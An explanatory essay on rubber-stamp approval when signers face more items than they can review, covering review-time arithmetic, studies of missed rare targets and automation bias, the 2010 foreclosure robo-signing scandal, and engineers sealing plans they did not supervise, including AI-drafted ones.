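# Robo-signing and rubber-stamp approval when there is more to sign than people can review

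## What a required signature promises, and how review time runs out

A sign-off requirement is a law, professional rule or company policy that lets a document or decision take effect only after a named person has approved it. For example, an engineer must seal the drawings of a bridge before anyone may build from them, and a judge must sign a warrant before the police may search a house. The signer is the person who gives the approval, by signature, seal or click, and who has to answer for it if the item turns out to be wrong.

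Every rule that requires a signature is based on the assumption that the signer has looked at the document. A real review is long and careful enough that the signer could find an error and refuse to sign. A signature without one is a nominal approval, or rubber stamp. The term "robo-signing", which means signing sworn documents in bulk without knowing whether their contents are true, spread during the US foreclosure scandal of 2010. Dishonesty explains some rubber-stamping, but volume alone is enough to cause it. A conscientious signer with ten times as many documents as they have time to review will also end up signing without a real review.

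### What the signature is for

People who write sign-off requirements usually want the signer to catch errors, and they want someone to sue, discipline or prosecute when an error gets through. They also want the people who prepare the documents to take more care because they expect a reader, and they want a record of who approved what, and when. Stephen Mason's legal history, *The Signature in Law*, gives a lawyer's version of this list. It puts evidence first, since a signature shows that the signer adopts the contents and accepts their legal effect. Signing also has a cautionary function, because the formality warns the signer to take care, and a protective one, because the party who receives the document can assume that the signer gave it full attention.

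Some of these purposes survive when a signer stops reading. The record is as complete as before, and the signer is still liable, at least on paper. But the signature no longer works as an error check, and once submitters realise this, it no longer works as a deterrent either. An organisation can therefore keep the two benefits that take almost no effort and lose the two that take labour. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can check, uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person left in that position, who absorbs the blame without real control.

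Electronic signing weakens the caution further. *The Signature in Law* describes the electronic signer as someone who causes software to sign, and cites Professor Chou's finding that people feel less involved when they sign this way. An "approve all" button also removes the limit that signing by hand puts on how fast a person can approve things.

One signature can also stand for different acts. For US food and drug companies, *Signature manifestations*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Four acts matter most across the professions.

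A person who signs an affidavit swears to facts, so reviewing it means checking those facts against their source. Someone who swears to personal knowledge without having any has sworn falsely, even if every figure is right. A lawyer who signs a brief she wrote certifies her own work, and because she did that work earlier, she can sign in a second and still be honest. An engineer who seals drawings by junior staff vouches for having supervised their work, which takes weeks. Reading the drawings carefully on the last afternoon does not replace that supervision. A judge who signs a warrant authorises an action, and she has to do nearly all of her review from the application in front of her.

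A signature that takes two seconds is therefore damning on an affidavit but may not indicate a problem on a brief. The work behind a signature can also change while the form stays the same. When staff or software start drafting what the signer used to write, the signer has to supervise the drafting and may not have set aside time for it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose V items arrive each month, a real review takes t minutes per item, and each signer has H minutes a month for reviewing. The work comes to V × t minutes. Dividing by H gives the number of signers, N:

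N = V × t / H

If the employer fixes the number of signers instead, the same equation gives the time available for each item:

t = N × H / V

A hypothetical licensing office receives 2,000 applications a month, and each needs 30 minutes of review. A signer can review for five hours a day, 20 days a month, so H, the review time per signer, is 20 × 5 × 60 = 6,000 minutes a month. The applications need 2,000 × 30 = 60,000 minutes, so the office needs 60,000 / 6,000 = 10 signers. If signers earn $60 an hour, each signature costs $30 in wages.

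Now applicants get drafting software and V rises to 20,000. The office can hire until it has 100 signers, which raises its monthly review cost from $60,000 to $600,000. It can keep its 10 signers and let the time per application fall to 10 × 6,000 / 20,000 = 3 minutes. Or it can keep both the 10 signers and the 30 minutes and review only 2,000 of the 20,000 applications, while the rest wait, are sent back or are approved unread. It can also combine these options, for example by having 20 signers spend 15 minutes per application and review 8,000.

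The equation sets no minimum for t, so review time can fall below three minutes. At ten seconds each, the 20,000 applications take about 3,300 minutes, so one person could sign them all in little more than half a month's reviewing time, at 17 cents an application. Every application would have a valid signature, and nine of the ten original jobs would be gone even though the volume had risen tenfold.

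A shorter t is sometimes legitimate, since software can do some checks properly, such as spotting a missing field or a sum that does not add up. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of how AI changes the demand for labour, splits checking into a share m that machines can do at scale and a remainder that needs people. If m is 0.2 and there are enough staff for half of the human part, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. For the licensing office, which has enough staff for a tenth of the human part, the same formula gives 0.28. The model covers only capacity, not how many errors are in the unchecked part or whether reviewers spend their time on the right items.

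Steady growth is harder to absorb than a single jump. Naito shows that if the reviewing load grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. With load growing 30% a year and staffing otherwise flat, doubling the reviewers postpones that moment by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Limiting incoming work lowers the growth rate itself. The preprint server arXiv did this in 2026 by restricting each submitter to two papers a month.

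The strength of this argument depends on whether compound growth lasts, and Naito presents the capacity constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The paper does report some large increases in volume. Across more than two million preprints, authors who adopted large language models raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting, though one month may be a spike. The argument also assumes an open population of submitters. A hospital, by contrast, may be able to hire fast enough because its own caseload sets the number of scans.

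When volume outgrows review time, reviewers can catch more errors while missing a larger share of them. Naito notes that if a fraction p of V items contain an error and reviewers detect a fraction d of those, the institution sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). If 2% of the licensing office's applications are bad, signers who handle 2,000 a month and detect 80% of the bad ones catch 32 and miss 8. At 20,000 a month, with detection down to 20%, they catch 80 and miss 320. A manager who counts only the catches would conclude that review had improved.

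Patent examination offers good evidence on what happens to real reviewers when t shrinks. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual US examiners through promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application. As examination time fell by roughly half between the junior and senior grades, examiners scrutinised applications less, and their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after controlling for years of experience. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the junior allotment would lower the office's overall grant rate by about 14 points. Comparing examiners with themselves rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lenient people get promoted.

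Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make a stronger claim about software teams. They argue that past some ratio of approvals to human capacity, review stops working altogether and becomes "ritual review", in which the reviewer keeps the authority to approve but no longer understands the thing approved. They derive this from assumptions and do not measure where the threshold lies. The patent figures look more like a gradual decline than a sudden collapse, although halving the time is a much smaller cut than dividing it by ten. The paper's point about records is harder to dispute. An approval after an hour's reading and an approval after none leave the same entry in the log, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell real review from nominal approval.

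### Why attention falls even when there is time

Even a signer who has the full thirty minutes can miss an error, partly because errors are rare. For a 2005 paper in *Nature*, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers with no screening experience to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays, taking as long as they liked over each. Wolfe's later account, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the design as 2,000 trials when tools were rare and a few hundred when they were common. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms fell as tools became rarer. After a long run of correct "no" answers, people gave up sooner and wanted more evidence before saying yes.

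Later experiments raised more questions about the explanation than about the finding. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the task with 20 young adults and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. When tools appeared in only 2% of images, people without the key missed 31% of them and people with it missed 10%. With the key, rarity no longer made a significant difference. Many of the misses happened because people answered too hastily and noticed the tool a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would affect radiologists, who take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray.

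Radiologists still seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in daily work. The laboratory session changed the setting as well as the rarity of cancer, and no one can raise the cancer rate in a real clinic to separate the two effects. Still, one would expect radiologists to take more care with apparently real patients, yet they missed more cancers in the clinic.

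Recent work suggests that people miss rare targets as much from boredom as from haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask what they were thinking about, and attributed most of the tendency to miss rare targets to wandering attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before answering. A legal minimum review time per item might therefore restore less scrutiny than its drafters expect. Planting known targets and giving feedback after each one reduced misses in Becker's experiments, but mainly for targets that looked like the planted ones.

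These findings all concern pictures, and a false statement in an affidavit does not stand out the way a hammer does among toys. The percentages will therefore not carry over to paperwork, though the effect probably runs in the same direction. If so, as drafts improve and errors become rarer, signers will be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

Software that gives the signer a recommendation adds a further problem, automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers errors of omission, where the person doesn't look because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong recommendation.

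*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented both the product and its errors, so the figures do not describe any deployed tool. But the 12 wrong suggestions gave readers plenty of chances to grow suspicious, and even the most experienced went along with many of them.

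### Whether the rule keeps the minutes in

Producing a signature costs the signer's hourly pay multiplied by t, the time spent on each item. A sign-off requirement alone guarantees a signature but doesn't set t. Unless something else does, whoever pays for signatures has a reason to look for a faster signer, and a signer paid a fixed fee per item has a reason to work faster. At $30 a signature, the careful reviewer in the licensing office earns $60 an hour and the ten-second signer earns $10,800. Competitors then undercut the fee until it covers only ten seconds of work plus whatever the signer wants for the risk of punishment.

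The test of each rule is whether it keeps t, the review time per item, from falling to almost nothing. A legal cap on daily workload might do this, as might a regulator who rereads samples or an opponent in court with a motive to check. The best evidence is a log of minutes spent per item, where one exists. The approval rate also helps but is harder to interpret. A signer who approves 99 items in 100 may be a rubber stamp, or her submitters may hold back bad items because they know she reads everything.

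## Foreclosure affidavits signed by the thousand

In about half of US states, a lender usually has to win a court case before it can take and sell the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. According to *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* by Carpenter (2010), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, the lender must prove that a valid mortgage exists between it and the borrower, and that the borrower has defaulted. Most borrowers do not contest the case, so there is rarely a trial at which a witness could explain the account. Instead, the court accepts an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who usually claims personal knowledge of the facts, and decides the case from the documents.

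Employees of a large bank don't see a borrower miss a payment, but the person who signs the affidavit can acquire personal knowledge by reviewing the company's records. The affidavit is therefore about as reliable as that review. Judges cannot inspect the bank's books, and Carpenter notes that mistakes are seldom visible in the affidavit itself. Many courts also require a notary, who certifies that the named person signed in the notary's presence but does not vouch for the contents.

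Mortgage servicers, which collect payments for whoever owns the loan, usually produce the affidavits. A servicer's main income is a fixed percentage of the principal, so a loan in default brings it far more work for the same basic fee, although it can recover some expenses through the foreclosure. At the end of 2010, according to a joint review by the Federal Reserve and three other regulators, 2.4 million US mortgages were in foreclosure and borrowers were at least 90 days behind on another two million. The 14 servicers in that review each handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month.

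### How GMAC and Chase produced the signatures

In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer for the Maine homeowner Nicole Bradbury, questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who led the "document execution team" at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. The transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), describes how an affidavit was prepared and signed. An outside law firm drafted the affidavit, figures included, and uploaded it to a shared computer system. Stephan's staff of 14 printed it, stamped his name and title on it, and brought it to him. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money held for taxes and insurance) with the borrower's record in GMAC's database "in general terms", then signed. His staff took the affidavit to a notary, who had not seen him sign, and sent it back to the law firm.

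Stephan did not read every paragraph or check whether the exhibits were attached. He agreed that, apart from the balances and the due date, he did not know whether anything in an affidavit was true. In the affidavit for Bradbury's case, he stated that he had the loan records under his "custody and control", by which he meant that he could look them up on a computer. He did not know how GMAC kept those records accurate. His training had lasted three days, with no written materials. He knew that judges relied on the affidavits, and he believed he was following company policy.

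Even his check of the figures was weak. The law firms had probably taken them from GMAC's records, in which case comparing the two could reveal a copying error but not a payment that GMAC had credited to the wrong account.

He estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. Six months earlier, in *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from a Florida case, he had estimated 10,000 a month. These totals include deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. At 400 documents in an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each, even if he took no breaks and spent no time on the second team he also ran. At 10,000 a month, he had about one minute for each.

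Stephan told Cox that an affidavit for summary judgment took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could have signed 96 in an eight-hour day, with no time for other documents. His estimate can be right only if these affidavits were a small part of what he signed and he signed the rest in seconds. At ten minutes each, 8,000 documents a month would have kept about eight people busy full time, and he was the only person on his team with authority to sign.

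His pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department processed, so payment per document cannot explain what he did. He earned a salary, law firms refilled his queue every day, and nobody above him checked the quality of what he signed.

Chase Home Finance had more signers. In the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010), Cottrell, one of its supervisors, said that "all the management", which she counted as eight people, signed 18,000 documents a month. Many accounts of the scandal attribute that total to her alone. Split evenly, it comes to 2,250 each, or roughly 107 per working day. If the managers did nothing else, they had four and a half minutes per document, nearly four times as long as Stephan. Cottrell used little of that time, describing her review as "more or less signing the document unless it's questionable", and she treated a document as questionable only when one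 of her staff brought her a problem.

An office can reasonably rely on staff to look up figures, but Cottrell swore to personal knowledge. When the borrower's lawyer asked whether she had any, she answered, "My own personal knowledge, no." Chase kept up the formalities better than GMAC did, since a notary worked in Cottrell's office and she said she made a verbal acknowledgment when she signed.

In the Florida case in which she testified, Cottrell had not looked at any promissory note (the borrower's written promise to pay) before she signed the affidavit stating that Chase could enforce it. Someone who checked the documents might have noticed that the copy attached to Chase's complaint was stamped "void", and that another copy in the court file lacked the slip attached to the copy she looked up on the morning she testified. She guessed that someone had voided the first copy because the amount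 was wrong, but she had done nothing to find out.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica gathered similar testimony in October 2010. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document. Herman John Kennerty of Wells Fargo signed fewer documents than the others but still checked only the dates. A former legal assistant at a Florida law firm described notaries who stamped papers before anyone had signed them, and a manager who taught colleagues to forge her signature. Overload is a better explanation for Stephan spending a minute on each document than for Kennerty's or Cottrell's habits.

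### Halts, orders and a prison sentence

On 20 September 2010 GMAC announced a problem with its signing procedure and suspended evictions in the 23 states where foreclosures normally go through the courts. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and PNC halted foreclosure sales in the same states. Bank of America extended its halt to all 50 states on 8 October, and ten days later said it would resume sales in the original 23 states. The attorneys general of all 50 states opened investigations.

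In the last quarter of 2010, bank examiners read about 2,800 files at the 14 servicers and interviewed signers and notaries. They commonly found too few people assigned to review, sign and notarise affidavits, and an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines". The servicers had done few internal audits, and these had missed the basic failures. In April 2011 the regulators issued formal orders against all 14 companies, requiring better staffing, training and control of outside law firms.

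In the best-known criminal case, which concerned a different practice, employees of DocX forged signatures on mortgage papers that the company prepared for servicers and filed with county property recorders. DocX was a subsidiary of the processing company Lender Processing Services. In 2013 a federal judge sentenced its former chief executive, Lorraine Brown, to five years in prison over what the Justice Department described as more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents in six years. MortgageOrb's *Former LPS Exec Gets Five Years For Mortgage Fraud Scheme* reports that prosecutors also accused her of using temporary workers as signers, and calls the case one of the few criminal prosecutions of a top mortgage executive to come out of the housing crisis.

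Carpenter's account of fraud law suggests why signers like Stephan were harder to prosecute. A prosecutor has to prove a material false statement and an intent to defraud. A signer who swore falsely about what he knew may still have believed the figures, and the borrower may really have defaulted. In that case both elements are difficult to prove, whereas a forged name is simpler.

Two state court systems responded by requiring further signatures. Florida's Supreme Court had already changed its rules in February 2010 to require foreclosure complaints to include a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the signer had read the complaint and believed it to be true. New York required an affirmation from the lender's lawyer, also under penalty of perjury. Someone who swears to an affidavit without reading it can also falsely declare that they have read it, but New York's rule at least moved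 the risk to a lawyer, who could lose their licence.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general reached the National Mortgage Settlement with the country's five largest servicers. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by the audit office of Congress, puts its value at about $25 billion in relief to distressed borrowers. The settlement also set rules for affidavits, and regulators later applied the same standards to another servicer, Ocwen, in whose case the *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014) spells them out:

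- The signer must personally review reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose.
- The servicer must employ enough people and give them "reasonable time to prepare, verify, and execute" the documents.
- The servicer may not pay staff or contractors by volume in ways that encourage haste.
- Signers must sign by hand, except in permitted electronic filings, and the servicer must keep a record of every notarisation.

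Some of the most concrete of these rules would not have changed how Stephan worked, because he already signed by hand, 400 times a day, and his pay did not depend on volume. The pay rule may have mattered more for contractors such as DocX. The rule that would have slowed Stephan down is the one about reasonable time, which does not specify a number of minutes or limit the documents per person.

Enforcement therefore depended on someone rereading the work. At each servicer, an internal review group separate from the foreclosure staff tested compliance and reported to an independent monitor, who hired outside professional firms to help him. National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation and up to $5 million for certain repeat violations.

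### Too many files to read again

The regulators' orders of April 2011 also required an Independent Foreclosure Review, in which servicers had to hire outside consultants to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, find the borrowers who had lost money through errors, and recommend compensation. Two later orders brought the number of servicers to 16. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible.

The consultants had to review every file for which a borrower requested it, every file in certain risky categories, such as those of borrowers in bankruptcy or on military service, and samples of others. Reading a file properly was slow because they had to check ownership of the loan, state foreclosure law, fees and any request for a loan modification. They generally tested each area separately, so one file could go through several reviews. According to Mondaq's *GAO Releases Report on Independent Foreclosure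 Review*, some consultants reported 16,000 test questions.

By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion. By December those working for the first servicers to settle had finished about 14% of their files. They expected to need at least $2 billion more, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, thought the work would take at least another one or two years. Meanwhile, in the four weeks to 27 December, borrowers submitted more than 135,000 new requests, an increase of 44%.

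The Comptroller's staff estimated that the finished review would award borrowers about $1.2 billion. The servicers would have paid consultants some $3.7 billion, about three times as much, to decide who should receive it. The regulators ended the review at 13 servicers in January 2013 and at two more that summer. These 15 companies agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash and to provide $6 billion in loan modifications and other help.

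Under the new arrangement, most servicers sorted borrowers into 11 categories based on their records, and nobody determined whether a particular borrower had been harmed. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged just under $900. GAO tested the regulators' assumptions and judged the total reasonable. Payments reached most borrowers by the end of 2013, when the consultants might still have been reviewing files.

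Like the licensing office in the previous section, the regulators could hire, skim or leave items unread. They first insisted on hiring, but when they saw the cost they chose to leave most of the files unread and pay everyone something. Volume was not the only problem. An earlier audit, GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), also blamed overly broad guidance and weak monitoring of whether consultants treated similar borrowers alike. But review did work at small volumes. EverBank, with less than 1% of the eligible borrowers, had finished its initial review, so the regulator based payments there on the findings. OneWest, with 192,000 borrowers, chose to continue its review.

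### How much harm the unread affidavits did

Servicers argued that the errors were in the paperwork and that no one had unfairly lost a home because of them. ProPublica quotes Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase: "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house."

The regulators' 2011 findings give him considerable support. The borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their payments. Servicers generally held the original notes and could show they had authority to foreclose. Where the sums in an affidavit were wrong, the error was typically under $500, and slightly less than half of these errors went against the borrower. Carpenter adds that a servicer can usually replace a defective affidavit with a sound one and continue, so most of the borrowers would eventually have lost their homes anyway.

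The examiners mostly compared affidavits with the servicers' own records and did not analyse full payment histories. If a servicer had misapplied a payment or charged an improper fee before the default, the affidavit would match the database, but both would be wrong. The examiners also chose files partly because of complaints or location and partly by judgment, so their sample cannot be used to estimate a national error rate.

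The abandoned review provides a rough estimate of how many borrowers were harmed. Consultants had found errors that cost the borrower money in 6.5% of the files they had finished by December 2012. The rate was zero at two servicers where they had finished under 5% of the files, and 23.9% at the servicer where they had finished the most, 57%. If 6.5% held for all 4.4 million borrowers, about 286,000 people would have suffered financial harm. This is little more than a guess, because the consultants took files in different orders and concentrated on risky loans and on borrowers who had asked for a review. Many of the errors concerned fees or loan modifications, which an affidavit signer might not have caught.

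A few hundred dollars is small compared with a mortgage, but the regulators warned that wrong charges can make it harder for a borrower to catch up. There is less evidence that companies foreclosed on loans they didn't own. Lenders had often sold the loans several times, and examiners found the transfers in order with limited exceptions, though some files needed extra documents to prove it. Carpenter had only anecdotal reports of rival companies claiming the same mortgage, or of foreclosures on homes with no mortgage debt.

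The examiners found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, because the borrower was protected by military service, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had qualified for a trial loan modification. A signer with time to look might have stopped some of them. Stephan testified that a loan modification would show up in the database he used to check figures, but he was not looking for one and did not know whether the affidavits mentioned modifications.

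Dimon's defence therefore seems right about most borrowers, but it is unproven for a minority whom nobody has counted. It also barely addresses the purpose of the signature. If 95 of every 100 affidavits were accurate, a signer who read none of them would be right 95 times, but the requirement exists to catch the other five. Judges granted foreclosures because they believed someone had checked the affidavits, and they would not knowingly have accepted a 95% guess in place of evidence.

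In the other half of the states, a lender can usually sell the home without going to court, and a borrower who objects has to sue, sometimes after posting a bond. If nobody reads the affidavits, the court process seems to give borrowers little extra protection. Stephan's signature did not protect Bradbury from errors in his paperwork, but it identified someone her lawyer, Cox, could question under oath about whether he had read it, and he had not. Carpenter suggests that court proceedings and the affidavits they required made the problems easier to discover.

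### Whether servicers gave the work more time

There is little evidence on whether the reforms led servicers to add staff or spend more time on each affidavit. The 2011 review found that most of the servicers either had too few people or had recently hired people with little servicing experience, so some hiring had begun before the orders took effect. In April 2013, according to a GAO follow-up, the Comptroller told large and midsize banks to review foreclosures before completing them. Comparing the number of signers and the minutes they spent per affidavit before and after 2012 would settle the question, but the settlement's affidavit rules did not require servicers to record either.

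GAO reported in 2014 that regulators were checking servicers' written policies on preventing foreclosures but not testing whether staff followed them. *Banks Continue to Violate Nationwide Servicer Settlement* (National Mortgage Professional, 2013) describes a survey in which California housing counsellors reported continuing breaches of the settlement. The survey drew on the counsellors' experience, and their main complaint was about the rule that each borrower should have a single contact person, so it does not show whether anyone was reading affidavits.

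The length of foreclosures is also a poor guide to how long signers spent on each affidavit. Delays already averaged 450 days in the last quarter of 2010, before the regulators had issued any orders, and the backlog of defaults accounts for at least part of that. A servicer that hired enough signers could have gone from one minute per affidavit to thirty without noticeably lengthening the process.

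Hiring enough signers to review the affidavits would have cost far less than delay. Carpenter cites an estimate that each extra month costs a servicer over $1,300 on a $200,000 loan, or about $43 a day. At the licensing office's $60 an hour, a half-hour review costs $30. A servicer with 25,000 foreclosures a month, all needing affidavits, would have needed about 75 full-time signers, at a cost of $750,000 a month. One month's delay on the same loans would cost it $32.5 million. Skipping the review saved money only until lawyers questioned the signers under oath, as they did in Florida and Maine in 2009 and 2010.

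## Engineers' seals on plans they did not supervise

An engineer who seals a finished design can no longer supervise its preparation, whereas a mortgage servicer's employee could have checked an affidavit on the day of signing. Every US state licenses professional engineers, and one of them must seal the plans for bridges, water systems and most large buildings. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number beside a signature. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the profession's main association, treats the seal as a sign that the engineer is taking "personal and professional responsibility" for the contents.

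Junior engineers, drafters and software do much of the drafting. This is legal as long as the engineer who seals the plans was in responsible charge, meaning that they directly controlled and personally supervised the work. Sealing plans without having prepared or supervised them is called plan stamping.

### How much work the seal requires

Alabama has unusually explicit rules. The ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50‐State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018), a compilation by construction lawyers, sets out four conditions that an Alabama engineer must meet and document to have been in responsible charge:

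- The client brought the job to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation of the plans and contributed to them before they were complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final plans.
- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

The first condition rules out a drafting company finding the customers and then looking for an engineer to seal the plans. Under the second, an engineer who first sees the plans when they are finished cannot seal them, however careful the review.

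Hawaii counts plan stamping as professional misconduct. Under the state licensing board's *Notice Regarding "Plan Stamping"* (2025), an engineer can supervise plans by directly controlling the work, in person or through communication devices, with detailed professional knowledge of it. Otherwise, the engineer must "substantially redraft, redraw, redesign, or recalculate" the plans.

Utah is more permissive. Its statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal plans that another licensed engineer or architect prepared, in Utah or any other state, after "a thorough review" and any necessary corrections. The same applies to plans by someone the law exempts from licensing. The section doesn't define "thorough".

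An engineer can adopt a stranger's finished plans in Utah by reading them, but in Hawaii has to redo a substantial part of them. For a design that took 40 hours, redoing the calculations might take 15 hours and a thorough reading four. At those rates, a Utah engineer could legally adopt nearly four times as many plans in a week as one in Hawaii.

A second advantage of the Hawaiian approach is that recalculating a design produces calculations that an investigator can ask to see, whereas reading it leaves no such record. Alabama also requires an engineer who takes over a design from an out-of-state colleague to build a complete file of calculations and code research, though drafters need not redraw anything. The engineer has the burden of proving that the file is adequate.

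Utah's rule still has a good argument for it. A competent engineer has already designed the building, and a second full design would cost the client a great deal and find only a few errors. The reviewing engineer only has to adapt the plans to local law and catch what the first engineer missed. This argument holds if the first engineer did the job properly and the second actually reads the plans.

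### The chief engineer with too many projects

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes rulings on anonymous and sometimes hypothetical cases. The rulings cannot take away anyone's licence, but they show how the profession reasons about its own rules. NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* describes Case 86-2, in which the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans by other registered engineers, who did not add their own seals. He sometimes also sealed plans by graduates who had no licence. He found it impossible to check the designs in detail because the firm had so many projects under way.

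He helped set the concept and requirements for each design, reviewed parts of it as work progressed, and answered technical questions. He thought this was enough because he had hired the engineers and trusted their ability.

The Board ruled that it was unethical for the chief engineer to seal plans that he had neither prepared nor "checked and reviewed in detail". The Society's code forbids engineers to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control", and the Board read those words strictly. It consulted a dictionary for "direction" and "control", and the model licensing law that the Society endorses, which defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The Board accepted that a large firm needs a chief engineer to give guidance and counsel, but found that guiding a project did not entitle him to seal its plans.

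The Board did not accept being busy as an excuse. It recommended that each registered engineer seal the part he or she prepared, and that registered engineers directly supervise the unlicensed graduates and seal their work. The chief engineer could then still sign for the project as a whole.

Having the registered engineers who design the projects also seal them provides enough supervision with little extra work. The case gives no numbers, but suppose the firm designs 200 projects a year and each needs 40 hours of supervision, or 8,000 hours in all. A chief engineer with 1,500 hours a year for this work can give each project only 7.5 hours. If 20 registered engineers seal ten projects each, each engineer needs 400 hours, most of which they have already spent on the design. The mortgage servicers could not do this, because nobody on their staff already knew whether the affidavits were true.

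Many engineers objected to the ruling. In Case 90-6, a later case about computer-aided drafting, NSPE acknowledged that the earlier decision seemed to conflict with prevailing practice and would have put a significant number of engineers in breach of the code. The Board said the code must not set an "impossible or idealistic standard". It would now allow the chief engineer to seal the plans if he had checked them "in some detail", which it called a clarification and not a reversal.

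"In some detail" is a much weaker standard than "in detail", and the Board did not say how much detail was enough. The change may have done little harm to plans by registered engineers, since a qualified person had done the work and only the name on the seal was wrong. The graduates' plans are more worrying, because if the chief engineer merely skimmed them, perhaps no licensed engineer had checked them properly. The Board could have kept the strict rule and insisted that registered engineers share the sealing, since the firm had enough of them to seal at least their own plans. Instead, it moved the standard towards what busy chief engineers were already doing.

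### Sealing what software drafted

Case 90-6 included a warning about engineers who trust a computer system because it has been reliable before and adopt its solution without fully understanding it. Case 24-2, in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, describes an engineer who did roughly that.

An experienced environmental engineer had to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's reports had retired. The engineer drafted the report with AI software, then checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. The engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool for the plans, gave its output a cursory review, adjusted it to the site and sealed it. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans left out safety features that local regulations required.

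The Board approved of how the engineer checked the report, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for not citing technical sources. It ruled that using AI for the plans was acceptable, but that sealing them was unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge. It said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the software, as for an intern, and then challenge its output.

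The ruling does not settle whether a careful check at the end can replace involvement from the start. It quotes the Society's definition of responsible charge, which says that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not enough. Utah's adoption rule does not meet that definition. Yet the Board accepted a thorough check of a finished AI draft as "direction and control" when the document was a report. One could reply that the engineer had monitored the site for over a year and knew the subject, so the software took over only the drafting.

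A lot of paid work depends on whether an engineer may seal plans after only a final check. If so, an engineer with AI drafting tools can seal as many plans as they can read. If the engineer must make or supervise the design decisions, software removes the drafting hours but not the hours spent deciding, which limit how many plans each engineer can seal.

State boards have so far kept the existing duty and asked for better records. Under the North Carolina licensing board's 2025 guidelines on artificial intelligence, engineers are fully responsible however much AI contributed, and should keep calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs as proof of responsible charge. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. Neither board's guidance on these points sets a minimum number of hours an engineer must spend,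 but records of inputs and outputs would make it easier to see whether the engineer had changed anything.

In Case 24-2 the Board found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract requires it, though the client still caught the errors.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowded dance because of an error that nobody had caught in time. The collapse killed 114 people and injured about 200.

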